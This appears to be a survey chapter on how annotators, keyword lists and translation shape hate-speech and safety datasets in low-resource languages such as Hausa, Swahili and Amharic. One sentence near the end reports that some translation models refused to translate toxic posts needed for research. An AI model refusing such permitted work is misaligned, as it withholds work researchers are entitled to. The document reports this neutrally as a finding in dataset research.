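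With three annotators, the network has only three lines, and the algorithm adds nothing useful to a list of the pairwise agreement scores. With 11 annotators, it has up to 55 lines, enough to suggest a split that the project could then investigate. But the method can sort only people in the pool. If they all came from one town, even a perfectly uniform network would not be evidence that people elsewhere agreed.

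### People differ more than groups do

Group averages can hide how much individuals vary. In *D3CODE*, agreement between people from the same region ranged from 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while agreement with people from other regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. In most regions, people agreed significantly more with each other than with people from elsewhere, but agreement within regions was still low. This was partly because Davani and colleagues deliberately chose many comments that had divided earlier annotators.

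*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), a companion paper on the same participants, found that regional differences remained after controlling for age, gender and social status. However, a person's moral values, measured by questionnaire, had a far larger effect than region. Similarly, *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual*, an earlier study of 18,125 ratings from crowd workers in 50 countries, found that interpretations varied more between individuals than between countries.

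Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether a person's group helps predict their labels once some of those labels are known. They used toxicity ratings that 5,002 Americans gave to 22,360 English comments. One model learned each person's rating habits separately. A second also learned habits shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third had the same structure as the second, but the researchers had shuffled people into random groups.

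| Macro F1 when predicting labels by | Individual habits only | With real gender groups | With false groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |

The real groups gave no significant improvement for any of the four traits. This is good evidence against assuming that one woman's labels represent women's views in general. It is weaker evidence that a project can ignore groups when hiring, because the models had about 22 labels from each person on average, whereas a recruiter usually has none and may know only a person's background. Orlikowski and colleagues also used a broad idea of toxicity, and they expect group membership to help more when texts attack the groups in question.

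Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos asked how much of the polarization among annotators any grouping could explain. For some comments with only five or six annotators, every subset of three or more people was still polarized, so no grouping could fully explain the polarization. In the DICES dataset, which had many more raters, they always found some subset that was not polarized. They suspect that the smaller pools lacked the people who would have formed such a group.

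They also found that ethnicity and gender explained part of the polarization in most of their datasets. The effects were often small. On a scale from −1 to 1, the two significant scores in the 350-conversation DICES set were −0.04 for Black raters and 0.07 for Asian raters. The largest score in any dataset, 0.53 for transgender annotators, was based on 31 labels. The paper's formula also contradicts its explanation of positive and negative scores, so the scores are better evidence that a trait contributes to polarization than of how it does so.

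### Does recruiting by quota help?

A quota reserves places for particular groups, such as one annotator from each of three regions. Its effect on the average label depends on how much of the variation between annotators comes from differences between the groups. In the earlier example, choosing three annotators at random gave the share of posts called hateful a standard error of 5.8 points. If differences between three equally large regions account for 10% of the variance between annotators, taking one person from each region reduces the error only to 5.5 points. If they account for half the variance, the error falls to 4.1 points.

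Most of the evidence above suggests that broad demographic traits are closer to the first case than the second. A quota by age or gender will therefore do little to make a small pool's labels more repeatable. Adding a fourth annotator from any group would usually help more, because it would reduce the error to 5.0 points.

The better reason for a quota is to bring in knowledge. A Lagos annotator would recognise *aboki* as an insult whatever their age or moral values, and adding more annotators from Kano would not supply that knowledge. Quotas should therefore be based on the groups, places and conflicts that appear in the texts, which a standard form asking for age, gender and education does not cover.

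Even then, one annotator per group isn't much. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns slurs that communities have reclaimed, objects that comparing insiders with outsiders assumes all members of a community experience hate in the same way. The lynching example supports this objection, because 30% of Black raters did not call that conversation unsafe, so one Black annotator chosen at random would have had a 30% chance of disagreeing with most of the group.

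### Mistakes to remove or views to keep

Researchers disagree about what to do when annotators from different backgrounds give different labels. Some treat the differences mainly as error. *HateDay* (2024) takes this approach. Its 36 annotators, three for each language or country, followed prescriptive guidelines. Each team repeated a pilot on 100 posts until its α reached 0.7, and its members then labeled 20,000 tweets each. A majority vote decided the gold label.

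There are good reasons to settle disagreements between annotators with a single label. A filter has to remove a post or leave it up, and users can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to everyone. Some disagreement also comes from carelessness. Even Aroyo and colleagues, who treat differences between raters as diversity rather than bias, discarded 19 of their 123 raters, including people who gave every conversation the same label.

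The opposing argument is that a single label hides whose opinion prevailed. Aroyo and colleagues argue that datasets should preserve differences within a population because they may be crucial to how well a model works in practice. But if every sincere view counts, so does the view of an annotator whose racist beliefs make anti-Black abuse seem harmless. Davani and colleagues decline to call any culture's labels more correct than another's, but they also point out that a group's higher or lower sensitivity does not by itself mean that moderation rules should differ for that group.

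Much of the dispute depends on why annotators disagree. In the Somali example, an annotator who does not know that the Jareer are a persecuted minority is missing a fact. A project that wants one correct label should prefer the annotator who knows it, even against a majority. If two annotators both know what an insult means and differ only on whether it is bad enough to count as hate, there may be no further fact that settles the question. The project then loses nothing by keeping both labels, and whoever runs the filter can decide openly how bad an insult must be to count as hate.

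The only annotator from a group is in a weak position under either approach. Suppose two members of a three-person pool agree perfectly in the pilot, and the third, the only one from a minority, often sees hate that they miss. The pool's α is roughly the average of its three pairwise scores, so it reaches 0.7 only if the third person's agreement with each of the others is at least 0.55. If the other two don't change their labels, repeated pilots will train the minority annotator to see less hate. Quality checks can do similar damage. Homan and colleagues describe flagging raters who disagreed with others unusually often, then inspecting their answers by hand before removing anyone. The inspection matters because a lone minority annotator in a small pool could easily disagree that often and still be right.

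Keeping every label preserves the dissent of a group's only annotator but makes it tempting to treat that dissent as the whole group's view. Statistical methods cannot correct this. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos cite NUTMEG, a 2025 model that tries to separate subgroup differences from noise, but the same problem arises when a subgroup has only one member, as with the lone Fulani annotator.

If a group has no annotators, majority voting and preserving disagreement both leave out its judgment. Giving more weight to minority labels doesn't help either, because the group has no labels to weight. A project can still publish which groups, regions and religions its annotators came from, so that a reader who sees a unanimous "neutral" on a post about the Jareer can check whether any Jareer annotator read it.

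## Which harms, targets and dialects go unlabelled?

Most posts never reach an annotator. A project first chooses which keywords, accounts and topics to collect posts from, and these choices determine which harms, targets, dialects and expressions appear in the labelled data. In a small language, the same people often choose the posts and label them. If they don't know an insult, they probably won't search for it, and they won't recognise it if it turns up anyway.

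### Choosing the keywords

*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* describes a Myanmar dataset that could include a post only if it contained a listed term and came from a listed Facebook page or group. The term list began with 128 Burmese terms from Hatebase, an online collection of hate terms. Three local experts removed 56 that they thought depended too much on context, and the team added 88 from Phandeeyar, a technology organisation in Myanmar. The experts also helped to list the pages and groups, starting with those they knew and following shares and mentions to others.

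Removing ambiguous terms saves work because these terms bring in many harmless posts. But they also include the insults that only some readers recognise. Under this practice, a Hausa project would have dropped *aboki*, and its annotators would rarely have seen the word used as an insult.

People are also bad at thinking of keywords, even for familiar subjects. In *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, King, Lam and Roberts (2017) asked 43 people, mostly politics students, for words that would pick out tweets about Obamacare, the US health-care law. The median list had eight words. Together they listed 149 different words, but 66% of these appeared on only one person's list. Three people with eight words each could have supplied at most 24 of the 149, or 16%.

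Almost all the words looked relevant once somebody had suggested them, so people recognise far more keywords than they can recall. King and colleagues link this to a finding from psychology that one example helps people remember others, but several make it harder. If the same holds for insults, a project that shows annotators a long list and asks what is missing may get fewer additions than one that asks for their words before showing the list.

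### How many insults does a list miss?

Only two terms appeared on both Burmese lists. In another five cases, a term on one list was part of a longer term on the other.

Capture–recapture estimation, which ecologists use to count the fish in a lake, can also estimate the number of Burmese hate terms. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Similarly, two of Phandeeyar's 88 terms, or 2.3%, were also among the 72 from Hatebase. If those 72 make up 2.3% of all Burmese hate terms, there are 72 × 88 / 2 = 3,168 in total.

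This simple formula tends to overestimate when there are few matches, so statisticians often use a corrected version. With lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ terms and $m$ matches, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{73 \times 89}{3} - 1 \approx 2{,}200$$

If the five partial matches count too, $m$ is 7 and the estimate falls to about 800 terms. The combined list of 158 terms would then contain about a fifth of the vocabulary, compared with about 7% on the stricter count. The list could miss a much smaller share of hateful posts than of terms, because many of the missing terms may be rare.

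Both totals are very uncertain. One more exact match would have lowered the first estimate to about 1,600, and one fewer would have raised it to about 3,200. The method also assumes that the lists are independent samples of the same vocabulary, but Phandeeyar gathered its terms while tracking hate related to COVID-19, whereas Hatebase is a general collection. Lists about different subjects overlap less, which makes the estimate too high. Notorious slurs have the opposite effect because they tend to appear on both lists.

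The method is least useful where a small project would most want it. Suppose two colleagues from Kano each list 80 insults, and 60 are the same. Together they have found 100 insults, and the formula estimates a total of about 107, so their list looks nearly complete. But the lists overlap because the colleagues know the same insults, so the formula has estimated only the vocabulary of their circle. Overlap between lists has the same weakness as agreement between annotators.

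### A lexicon built in workshops

Many more people contributed to the Ethiopian list. *Resources for Annotating Hate Speech in Social Media Platforms Used in Ethiopia* (Ibrahim, Mulford and colleagues, 2024) compiles 2,058 terms in Amharic, Afaan Oromo, Tigrigna and English from existing lists, interviews and a roundtable of 21 people from civil society, UN agencies and women's rights groups. According to the Centre for Information Resilience's *Normalised and invisible* (2024), a longer account of the same project, the team consulted 42 people in July 2023. The project kept ambiguous terms, unlike the Burmese one, and relied on annotators to reject the harmless posts.

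The lexicon is about 13 times as long as the Burmese one, but it covers four languages, so it averages only about 500 terms in each. Nearly half the terms concern gender, which reflects the project's main focus on abuse of women.

| Target | Share of terms in the lexicon | Share of hateful posts found |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Religion | 10.5% | 17.5% |
| Ethnicity | 9.1% | 44.5% |

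Ethnic hate was the most common kind, even though few of the terms were about ethnicity. With more such terms, the team might have found a larger share. Only posts containing a listed term could be selected, so the right-hand column doesn't show how hate is distributed in Ethiopia.

A longer keyword list would still miss some abuse. In many conversations during the consultations, people did not regard gender stereotypes or remarks about women's inferiority as hate speech. Workshop participants thought such abuse had become so normal that people no longer noticed it. People are unlikely to suggest terms for abuse they don't notice. Keyword searches also missed insults inside images, and they cannot identify when "she" is used to insult a man, an example one participant mentioned.

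Dozens of people helped with the vocabulary, but very few labelled the posts. One person labelled all the Tigrigna posts and another labelled all the Afaan Oromo posts. The team saw no need to check agreement in these two languages because both people had already taken part in a check on Amharic. In that check, κ between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.32 to 0.46. This is weak support for relying on one person's judgment in another language.

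### An audit of Hausa, Swahili and French data

In August 2026, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru published *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, an audit of the datasets such projects had produced. They examined each language's part of a dataset, or "slice", separately because a multilingual dataset can be good overall and poor in one language. Their 25 slices (seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French) came from 21 resources.

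For each slice, they filled in 31 fields, such as who wrote the texts, who labelled them and which harms they covered. They checked the answers against the paper's methods section, the online repository and the files in it. Checking the files mattered because some datasets' descriptions don't match what people can download. TukaBench, a set of prompts for testing whether models can be tricked into harmful answers, has 986 Hausa prompts according to its paper but only 300 in its release. NaijaOffens, one of the seven Hausa slices, is described as having 17,150 labelled tweets, but nobody outside the project can download them.

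The audit sorted the contents into six kinds of harm. In the table, "native" marks texts that people originally wrote in that language, and "adapted" marks translations that native speakers adjusted to the local culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Self-harm | None | Adapted | Native and translated |
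| Extremism | None | Native, incitement only | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Adapted | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

The most worrying gap is self-harm in Hausa, for which the audit found no data, not even translated data. A developer could not use these datasets to test how a chatbot responds to a suicidal message in Hausa. Translated prompts would help only partly, because people often talk about suicide in idioms and euphemisms that differ between languages.

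The Hausa gap in extremism depends partly on how the category is defined. LSR contains native Hausa prompts about violence against individuals, but the audit's category covers only ideological or communal violence. LSR is also very small. One author wrote 14 prompts per language, and no other native speaker reviewed them.

A shortage of resources only partly explains which harms lack native data. Hausa, which has the fewest resources of the three languages, covers the fewest harms, but Swahili and French each have native data for four of the six, although French has more resources. Swahili has native misinformation data and French does not, because researchers responded to an election by collecting political tweets in Swahili and English. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that coverage depends partly on what a language's researchers have had reason to study. In a language with few researchers,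 one team's interests can decide whether a category of harm has any data. Greater resources also do not guarantee careful labels. One French collection, PolygloToxicityPrompts, has 25,000 prompts but no human harm labels, only scores from software.

Every slice uses the Latin alphabet, so none covers Ajami, the Arabic-derived script in which some people write Hausa. Nearly all the native Hausa and Swahili data come from Twitter. The African data cover language mixing better than the French data do, since four slices deliberately include posts that mix Hausa or Swahili with English. But the Swahili misinformation dataset contains 6,345 mixed posts and only 211 in Swahili alone. At least two of the Swahili sources are Kenyan, so a filter trained on them might do worse on posts from Tanzania, where people mix in less English.

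### How much checking and how many posts?

Only six of the 25 slices had an agreement score for their own language. The audit did not count scores averaged over a whole collection.

| Slice | Language | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AfriHate | Hausa | 0.75 |
| AfriSenti | Hausa | 0.66 |
| AfriHate | Swahili | 0.55 |
| Political hate speech | Swahili | 0.44, later 0.55 |
| XtremeSpeech | Swahili (Kenya) | 0.13 |
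| PolyGuard | French | 0.47 |

AfriSenti's labels record sentiment, so only five of these scores are about harm. They also use different formulas, so ranking them is unreliable. The lowest comes from a project that took unusual care to recruit local fact-checkers. According to the audit, the project's categories contributed more to the low score than its annotators did.

Some projects used a spot check instead of measuring agreement between annotators. For UbuntuGuard, a set of synthetic conversations for testing safety filters, one native speaker checked twenty sampled items in each language. Even if the checker had found no faults and missed none, as many as 14% of the remaining items could have been faulty, at the 95% confidence level. The same amount of checking can also leave a lot undetected in one language, as the project's automatic translation scores show. Its Swahili policy documents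 scored 93, but its Hausa ones scored 66 and were released despite the project's own minimum of 70.

The number of Swahili datasets is misleading too, because several contain the same posts. AfriHate built its Swahili data by relabelling posts from AfriSenti, the election misinformation dataset and an older collection of Kenyan hate speech. The political hate-speech dataset, with 101,014 items, combines the same three sources. A filter that does well on two of these datasets has not necessarily passed two independent tests, and it may have been trained on some of the test posts. Relabelling also can't recover posts that were left out of the original datasets. According to the audit, offensive posts were deleted from one sentiment dataset, now used for safety work, when it was made.

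In the audit, one person assessed each slice, and nobody measured how often a second person would have agreed. The search was not exhaustive, and Onuoha and colleagues think they probably missed some Hausa or Swahili resources. "None" in the table therefore means that they found none. In particular, they may have found no native French misinformation data because of where they looked.

### Why the test score doesn't show the gap

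Suppose a language has 1,000 hateful posts, of which 300 contain a term on the pool's list. A filter trained on posts found with that list catches 90% of the 300 but only 20% of the other 700, for a total of 410 posts, or 41%. If the pool uses the same list to collect a test set, every hateful post in the test will contain a listed term, and the filter will appear to catch 90%. Using the list to collect more test posts, or adding more labels per post, would not correct this overestimate.

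The Nigerian project *NaijaHate* measured how much hate a keyword list can miss. Tonneau and colleagues used 89 hateful terms and 45 terms for often-targeted groups to collect part of their training data. They then labelled 30,000 random tweets. Only 49 were hateful, and about 46 of those contained none of the terms.

Their best filters reached an average precision of 83% to 90% on test sets rich in hate but only 34% on the random tweets. Average precision is high when a filter ranks hateful posts above harmless ones. Missing coverage explains only part of the drop, because hate is also much rarer in random tweets. For example, a filter might catch 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flag 1% of the rest. If 30% of all posts are hateful, 97% of the posts it flags will be hateful. If only 0.16% are, as in the random sample, that share falls to 11% for the same filter.

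Tonneau and colleagues separated the two causes in a further experiment. They trained filters on two sets of tweets of the same size and with the same share of hate. They collected one set by keyword and the other by using a model to find likely hate. Of the hateful tweets the model found, 72.5% contained no keyword. Filters trained on the second set did better on the random tweets. Since the test was the same for both, the rarity of hate cannot explain the difference.

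Leaving some targets unlabelled causes similar problems. A model trained on tweets labelled only for hate against Fulani herdsmen scored 62% on other tweets from the same dataset but 3.3% on the random sample, partly because it missed other kinds of hate, such as misogyny. The same model scored 22.5% on the random sample when trained on the *NaijaHate* data.

*HateDay* found a similar pattern across twelve languages and countries. Filters did better where the targets researchers had studied matched the targets of real hate (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data made no significant difference. However, twelve cases is a small sample, and one of the best results came from India, where hate was also most common and therefore easier to find. The biggest mismatch was political hate, which made up 66% of the hate in German tweets but had often been neglected by researchers.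 Some of that neglect comes from how hate is defined. Ethiopia's legal definition, for instance, does not protect political groups, whereas *AfriHate* records politics as a target.

A random sample avoids the bias of a keyword list, but few small pools of annotators could label a large enough one. About 1% of the Nigerian tweets were in Hausa, so 30,000 random tweets would include about 300 Hausa ones, and probably none of those would be hateful. If hate is as rare in Hausa as in the whole sample, annotators would have to read about 62,500 Hausa tweets to find 100 hateful ones. If three annotators each labelled every tweet, they would have to give 187,500 labels.

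Labelling even a few new posts can help a pool of annotators find some of the gaps in its own list of terms. When the Myanmar team's experts labelled new Facebook posts and compared their answers with the classifier's, they found that it missed hateful posts without the usual terms. But annotators can't find hate they don't recognise, so even a random sample would not have shown the Kano annotators that *aboki* can be an insult.

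## Can outsiders stand in for qualified speakers?

A project that can't find enough qualified annotators can open the task to a crowd platform, hire people who learned the language later in life, hire emigrants, or translate the posts and have anyone label them. All four bring in people from outside the local circle, which could reduce shared errors, but these people may not understand the posts.

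### An Amharic task on a crowd platform

Ethiopia went through an assassination, a massacre or another political crisis every June from 2018 to 2022. In 2022, Ayele, Belay and colleagues collected 5,400 Amharic tweets for *The 5Js in Ethiopia*, drawn from the weeks after these events. They posted the tweets on Toloka, where a project can choose workers by country or declared language. Three workers labelled each tweet as hate, offensive, normal or unsure. Workers first practised on 20 tweets, then earned $0.10 for each set of 15. Each set included one control tweet whose correct label the team already had.

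The team ran two pilots of 200 tweets each. In the first, 14 workers reached a Fleiss' κ of 0.15. The team concluded from the answers to the control tweets that some workers were probably pasting the tweets into Google Translate. It blocked those workers and warned four others about careless labelling. The second pilot, with 29 workers, most of them new, reached 0.25.

The 579 workers were in 27 countries, including 207 in Ethiopia, 197 in Pakistan and 65 in the United States. Toloka is unlikely to have had almost as many Amharic speakers in Pakistan as in Ethiopia. The team barred 154 workers from the project, and the final κ was 0.34.

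Partway through, the team tried admitting only workers in Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, where Amharic speakers were likely to be. Nobody started the task in two days. When the team reopened it to self-declared Amharic speakers everywhere, workers finished it in an hour and a half. The same thing happened when the team tried the restriction again.

The control tweets were a weak filter. In one batch, the average worker completed about 2.5 sets and so saw two or three controls. Someone choosing at random among hate, offensive and normal would get two controls right one time in nine, and someone using a translator would presumably do better. Speed didn't help identify unqualified workers either, because workers in that batch spent about 21 seconds on each tweet, close to the 24 or so that native speakers took on the group's next project.

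Majority voting did not solve the problem. The three workers chose three different labels for 801 tweets, or 15%. Picking at random among the three main categories would have produced three different labels for 22%. A fourth worker settled most of these cases, and the team discarded the remaining 134.

Some of the settled labels were wrong too. Ayele and colleagues show two tweets that attacked ethnic groups but whose final label was normal, and two harmless ones that all three workers labeled as hate. Workers who paste a tweet into the same translator read the same English sentence, so even strangers can make the same mistake.

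### The same group's work with native speakers

The group then went back to hiring people directly. *Exploring Amharic Hate Speech Data Collection and Classification Approaches* (Ayele, Yimam and colleagues) used two native speakers to label each tweet and a third, the curator, to decide the gold label. The later *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (Ayele, Jalew and colleagues, 2024) used 11 native speakers, all master's students or graduates, with five labelling each tweet.

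| | Toloka workers | Two native speakers and a curator | Eleven native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 5,400 | 15,100 | 8,300 |
| Selection | By keyword, after June events | 70% with hate keywords, 30% without | By keyword and by political events |
| Independent labels per tweet | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Preparation | 20 practice tweets | Manual and intensive training | Training, test tasks and group review |
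| Pay per label | $0.007 | $0.01 | $0.03 |
| Agreement | Fleiss' κ 0.34 | Cohen's κ 0.48 | Fleiss' κ 0.49 |

The rise in agreement from 0.34 to about 0.48 may have causes other than knowledge of Amharic. The native speakers also had more training and better pay, and they labelled different tweets from different periods. The 11 annotators had to record each tweet's target and rate its intensity from 1 to 5, which may have made them read more closely. Low agreement doesn't prove that annotators can't read the language. Ayele and colleagues cite a crowdsourced study by Ousidhoum and colleagues that reached only 0.15 in English, 0.20 in Arabic and 0.24 in French.

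Five of the 11 annotators labelled each tweet. All five agreed on 39% of tweets overall, including 49% of normal tweets, 38% of hateful ones and 31% of offensive ones. The overall figure makes agreement look worse than it was, because an average pair of annotators agreed on roughly 68% of tweets, as estimated from κ and the share of each gold label.

The group itself called the Toloka dataset low quality. The same kind of language model, trained and tested on each dataset, scored an F1 of 0.50 on the Toloka labels and 0.70 on the native speakers' labels. That comparison is also unfair to the crowd, because the second dataset was almost three times as large. In a fair test, crowd workers and native speakers would label the same tweets with the same instructions. The group listed a comparison of this kind as future work.

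Native speakers also made mistakes. Ayele and colleagues had a lawyer, a political scientist and a media scholar examine a quarter of the tweets on which the best model disagreed with the gold label. The experts blamed the annotators for 28.8% of these disagreements. The model disagreed with the gold label on 31% of the test tweets, so about 9% of the gold labels were probably wrong. The true figure could be higher, because the experts did not look for tweets that the model and the annotators had both mislabeled.

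### People who learned the language later

Besides having gaps in vocabulary, second-language annotators may react differently to harmful text. Bilingual people tend to feel swearwords less strongly in their second language, and they sometimes judge moral dilemmas differently in it. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, tested whether this affects hate labels.

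They recruited native German speakers who were fluent in English and showed them 96 comments, half in each language. At least two weeks later, the same people labelled the same comments again, half in the same language as before and half in the other. If insults felt weaker in English, people should have changed their labels more often for the comments that switched language.

| Second round | Same label as before | Cohen's κ |
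|---|---|---|
| Same language | 72.3% | 0.44 |
| Other language | 76.9% | 0.53 |
| All comments | 74.5% | 0.49 |

Contrary to expectation, labels were slightly more stable when the language changed, although 8 of the 22 people in the analysis showed the opposite pattern. People reversed a quarter of their own labels, whatever the language. One person repeated only 20% of theirs, far fewer than they would have by tossing a coin. This is hard to explain, since everyone in the analysis had passed all the attention checks. With so much inconsistency, a modest effect of language would be hard to see, and Abercrombie and colleagues suspect that 96 comments were too few to isolate one.

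The experiment also compared the group's majority labels with the original ones, which two native English speakers had given to the English texts. The two sets matched on 74% of comments when the annotators read the original English, their second language, and on 69% when they read a translation into German, their first. The gap is small, but it suggests that translation can lower agreement with the original labels at least as much as reading in a second language does.

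This result may not apply to Tigrinya or Twi. English and German are closely related, and many Germans read English online every day. The comments came from the Fox News website, and Abercrombie and colleagues chose them partly because people abroad would know the events. The experiment therefore tested whether a familiar insult feels weaker in a second language. In small languages, the bigger problem is failing to recognise an unfamiliar insult, which the experiment did not test.

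Second-language speakers vary in how well they can judge harm. Amharic is the working language of Ethiopia's federal government, so many Ethiopians use it alongside another mother tongue. A native Oromo speaker who has read Amharic insults about Oromo people for years may be better qualified to label them than a native Amharic speaker who has never noticed them. Requiring native speakers would exclude that person. A foreigner who learned Amharic from a textbook would be a much worse choice, even with the same score on a language test.

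### Emigrants

Emigrants usually speak the language fluently but have less contact with current events. One tweet in the Toloka data reads, in translation, "the dispersed flour comes as a storm". It was posted in July 2021, when Tigrayan rebels captured North Wollo months after the government had announced their complete destruction. An Ethiopian who had emigrated ten years earlier would know every word but understand the line only if they had followed the war.

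Some of the 65 Toloka workers in the United States were probably Ethiopian emigrants. The team did not report agreement by country, so we can't tell whether the US workers did better than those in Pakistan. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* provides indirect evidence. It found that people in culturally distant English-speaking countries agreed with each other less than randomly mixed groups did, so people who share a language don't necessarily share a standard. But those annotators lived in different countries, and emigrants may keep the standards of their home country for decades.

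Projects hire people abroad anyway, because that is where they can reach them. A Cantonese test described in the next section had judges in Canada. The annotators for *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) lived in France, Britain or the United States and had to be native speakers or at C2, the top level of the European scale for language skills. The three Spanish annotators spoke Cuban, European and Rioplatense Spanish, which is a good spread for three people but leaves only one speaker of each variety. For emigrants from a small language community, it would be more useful to ask when they left, which region they came from and whether they still read the community's social media.

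### Screening people by what they declare

In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) built a safety filter for 17 languages, mostly by translating English examples and keeping their labels. To check the translations, they hired 191 people through Prolific, selected by the languages listed on their profiles, an approval rate of at least 90% and 100 to 10,000 earlier tasks. For 50 texts in each of 16 languages, three people per text marked both the English original and the translation as harmful or safe.

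| Language | α, English original | α, translation | α between the two majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Chinese | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Czech | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Dutch | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| French | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| German | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Hindi | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Italian | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Japanese | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Korean | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
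| Polish | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Portuguese | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
| Russian | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Spanish | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Swedish | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Thai | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

The paper gives an average α of 0.46, but the scores in its table average about 0.41 for both the originals and the translations. With 50 texts per language, the differences between languages mean little.

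Kumar and colleagues conclude from the last column that translation preserved the meaning of the originals. The design can't show that, because the same people judged both versions. Someone who read no Thai could have labelled the English text and copied the label to the Thai version, producing a perfect match. Having separate groups judge the two versions would have removed this problem.

The annotators' self-reported ethnicities give some reason to doubt the screening. Five of the languages were Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Thai, but only 10 of the 191 people described themselves as Asian. Each person labelled 10 texts, so each language needed 15 people, or 75 places for the five. Those 10 people could have filled at most 50 of the places, even if they had all worked on all five languages. People of any ethnicity can be fluent in these languages, and some of the other annotators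 surely were. But a short test in each language would have taken little work compared with building the filter, and it would have shown who was fluent. The problem would probably be worse in small languages, which PolyGuard does not cover, because fewer real speakers are available to fill the places.

### What translation removes and adds

Translation can make a text more or less harmful. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, uses "deleted toxicity" for output with fewer toxic items than the source and "added toxicity" for output with more. The paper concentrates on added toxicity because users of translation mind it more. For labelling, deleted toxicity is probably more serious, since annotators can't flag an insult that the translation has removed.

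In *Is Hate Lost in Translation?*, Chan, Nguyen and Joshi (2024) measured how translation affects the classification of hate against LGBTQIA+ people. They had GPT-3.5 classify posts in the original language, translate them into English and classify the translations.

| Language | Hate found in originals | Hate found in translations |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 89% | 68% |
| Chinese | 74% | 66% |
| Mixed English and Tamil | 50% | 29% |

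In Italian, the share of hate that the model missed rose from 11% to 32%. Native speakers who reviewed the errors found that slang was often the cause. The model had translated *ricchione*, a southern Italian slur for gay men, as "rich man", and *busone*, a northern one, as "big bus". A Tamil post that used "9" as slang for a transgender person was translated as "you are a 9 out of 10". Translation also added harm that wasn't in the original. A common Italian oath about the Madonna, which has nothing to do with gay people, became a string of obscenities in English, and the model labelled it as hate.

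Models newer than GPT-3.5 must know more Italian slang, but they are likely to know less of the slang of a language with little text online than they do of Italian slang. Fluent translations also make the problem harder to spot, because someone who reads "Sala is a rich man" has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) aimed to keep harmful expressions intact but still found implicit or context-dependent abuse difficult to detect.

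*Translate, then Detect* (2025), from researchers at Meta and two universities, is more favourable to translation. It compared running an existing toxicity classifier on the original post with translating the post into English and running an English classifier. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages when the existing classifier had not been trained on the same kind of data as the test posts. The researchers counted the best of many combinations of translator and classifier, which gave translation more chances to come out ahead, but it still did better in 12 of 16 languages with one fixed classifier. Against classifiers trained on the same kind of data, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

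The two papers are compatible. GPT-3.5 could process Italian fairly well, so translating the text mainly lost information. A classifier trained on very little text in a language gets less from the original, so translation loses less. But the advantage of translation shrank in languages with less text online and worse translation systems, where qualified annotators also tend to be scarcest. Some translation models also refused to translate toxic posts, so the most important texts could be left out. Further training on translation fixed this in every case that people checked by hand. Translation is still not good enough for gold labels. The study compared every method with labels that people had given to the original texts, and without those labels nobody could have known which method worked best.

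### Human readers of translated posts

In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) picked 16 Korean comments that depended on Korean culture and gave English translations to two graduate students, one from Indonesia and one from Germany. Each student judged nine (56%) correctly. Both marked a call to "root out pro-Japanese collaborators" as offensive because of the words "root out". Korean annotators had not, since the collaborators are people who helped Japan's colonial rule, and Koreans widely condemn them.

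The students could also answer "I don't know". They did so in 8 of their 32 judgments and were wrong in another 6. Passing the uncertain cases to a Korean speaker would therefore have caught just over half the failures, but the 6 wrong answers would have gone into the dataset unflagged.

Background notes helped three outsiders judge another 12 comments. A language model searched the web and wrote factual notes on the names, attitudes and jokes in the comments, but left out whether the comments were offensive. The outsiders were right 22% of the time without the notes and 61% with them. That is a large gain, but it amounts to 14 more correct answers out of 36. They were also judging the same comments for a second time, and no comparison group did so without notes, so the second look may explain some of the gain. In a language with little text online, a web search would also find less to put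 in the notes.

Park and colleagues report that outsiders with notes labelled 73% of comments correctly in their final test, compared with 89% for Korean annotators. However, the outsiders labelled a different, harder set of comments. The Korean figure is also inflated because each annotator's own vote helped to decide the right answer, so the size of the real gap is unknown.

### Work that outsiders can do

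Outsiders can safely take over work that doesn't depend on the meaning of the insult. They can remove duplicates and spam, check that each file matches its description, and flag posts in the wrong script. They can also catch some direct threats and abuse in translation. This screening can save qualified annotators' time, as long as outsiders only move posts up the queue and never remove them. If they discard whatever looks harmless in English, an insult translated as "rich man" will never reach an Italian.

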